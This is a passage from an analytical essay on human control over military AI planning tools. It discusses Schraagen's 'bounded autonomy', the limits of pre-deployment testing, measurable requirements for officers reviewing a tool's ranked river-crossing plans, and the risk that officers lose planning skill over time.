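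Schraagen proposes the term "bounded autonomy", by analogy with bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people reason within tight limits on knowledge and attention. In Schraagen's account, people have mission autonomy, which means they decide what a system should do and within what constraints. The machine has platform autonomy, which is freedom to act within those constraints. Umbrello (2021) likewise argues that the debate over "full" autonomy ignores military planning and the design requirements for autonomous weapons.

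The sample requirements do not use the word "autonomy," so they apply to the planning tool even if people disagree about whether it is autonomous.

They are more exposed to Schraagen's questions about human control: over what, by whom and to what end? The table covers one major's control over one ranked plan, mainly to catch mistakes. Schraagen would also consider earlier decisions, since targeting often involves hundreds of people working over months. For the river crossing, Schraagen would include whoever decided which reports the tool could read and whoever set the staff's timetable. Requirements for the major's forty minutes can't make up for a bad decision by either of them. A program therefore needs requirements for those earlier steps too, such as a deadline for loading new engineer reports into the tool.

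Eggert, another contributor to the book, objects that control before activation doesn't show that people can do without it afterwards. Schraagen replies that if a weapon behaved in ways its constraints should have prevented, proper testing would have revealed the problem. This reply is the weakest step in the argument, because elsewhere in the chapter Schraagen warns that surprise is "continuous and ever-present" and that test conditions often fail to represent real use. If so, testing will miss some faults, and someone has to be able to catch them later. With a planning tool, the major usually has minutes rather than seconds, so there is little reason to give up the chance to catch them.

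### Conditions for judgment and judgment itself

Researchers who propose measurable conditions make modest claims for them. Boardman and McNeish describe the NATO drafts as examples that might help produce a system technologically capable of supporting human control. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that their design patterns support control but do not guarantee it. On this view, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for human judgment.

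The conditions are necessary for a force that has to rely on ordinary officers in ordinary circumstances, but not for every good decision. An experienced major might glance at the ranking, distrust the northern bridge because the spring had been wet, and reject it in two minutes without opening a report. That would be good judgment with almost none of the conditions in place, but a program can't specify that the officer on duty will have such knowledge.

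Judgment may also change in ways a short test would miss. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from January 2025, argues that working with AI could profoundly alter people's ability to make choices and act, as they come to share that ability with machines. After a year with the planning tool, officers might still find every planted fault but no longer think of plans the tool hasn't offered. A unit could check for this by having its staff plan one crossing a year without the tool and comparing the range of ideas with earlier years.

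Suppose two majors meet every threshold in the table. Both know that the pier is damaged and that the southern crossing is sound but within range of enemy artillery. One recommends crossing in the south before dawn. The other recommends asking higher headquarters for six hours to repair the northern bridge, a delay that would leave a neighbouring brigade without support. Testers would give them the same score, and the commander would still have to decide which was right.
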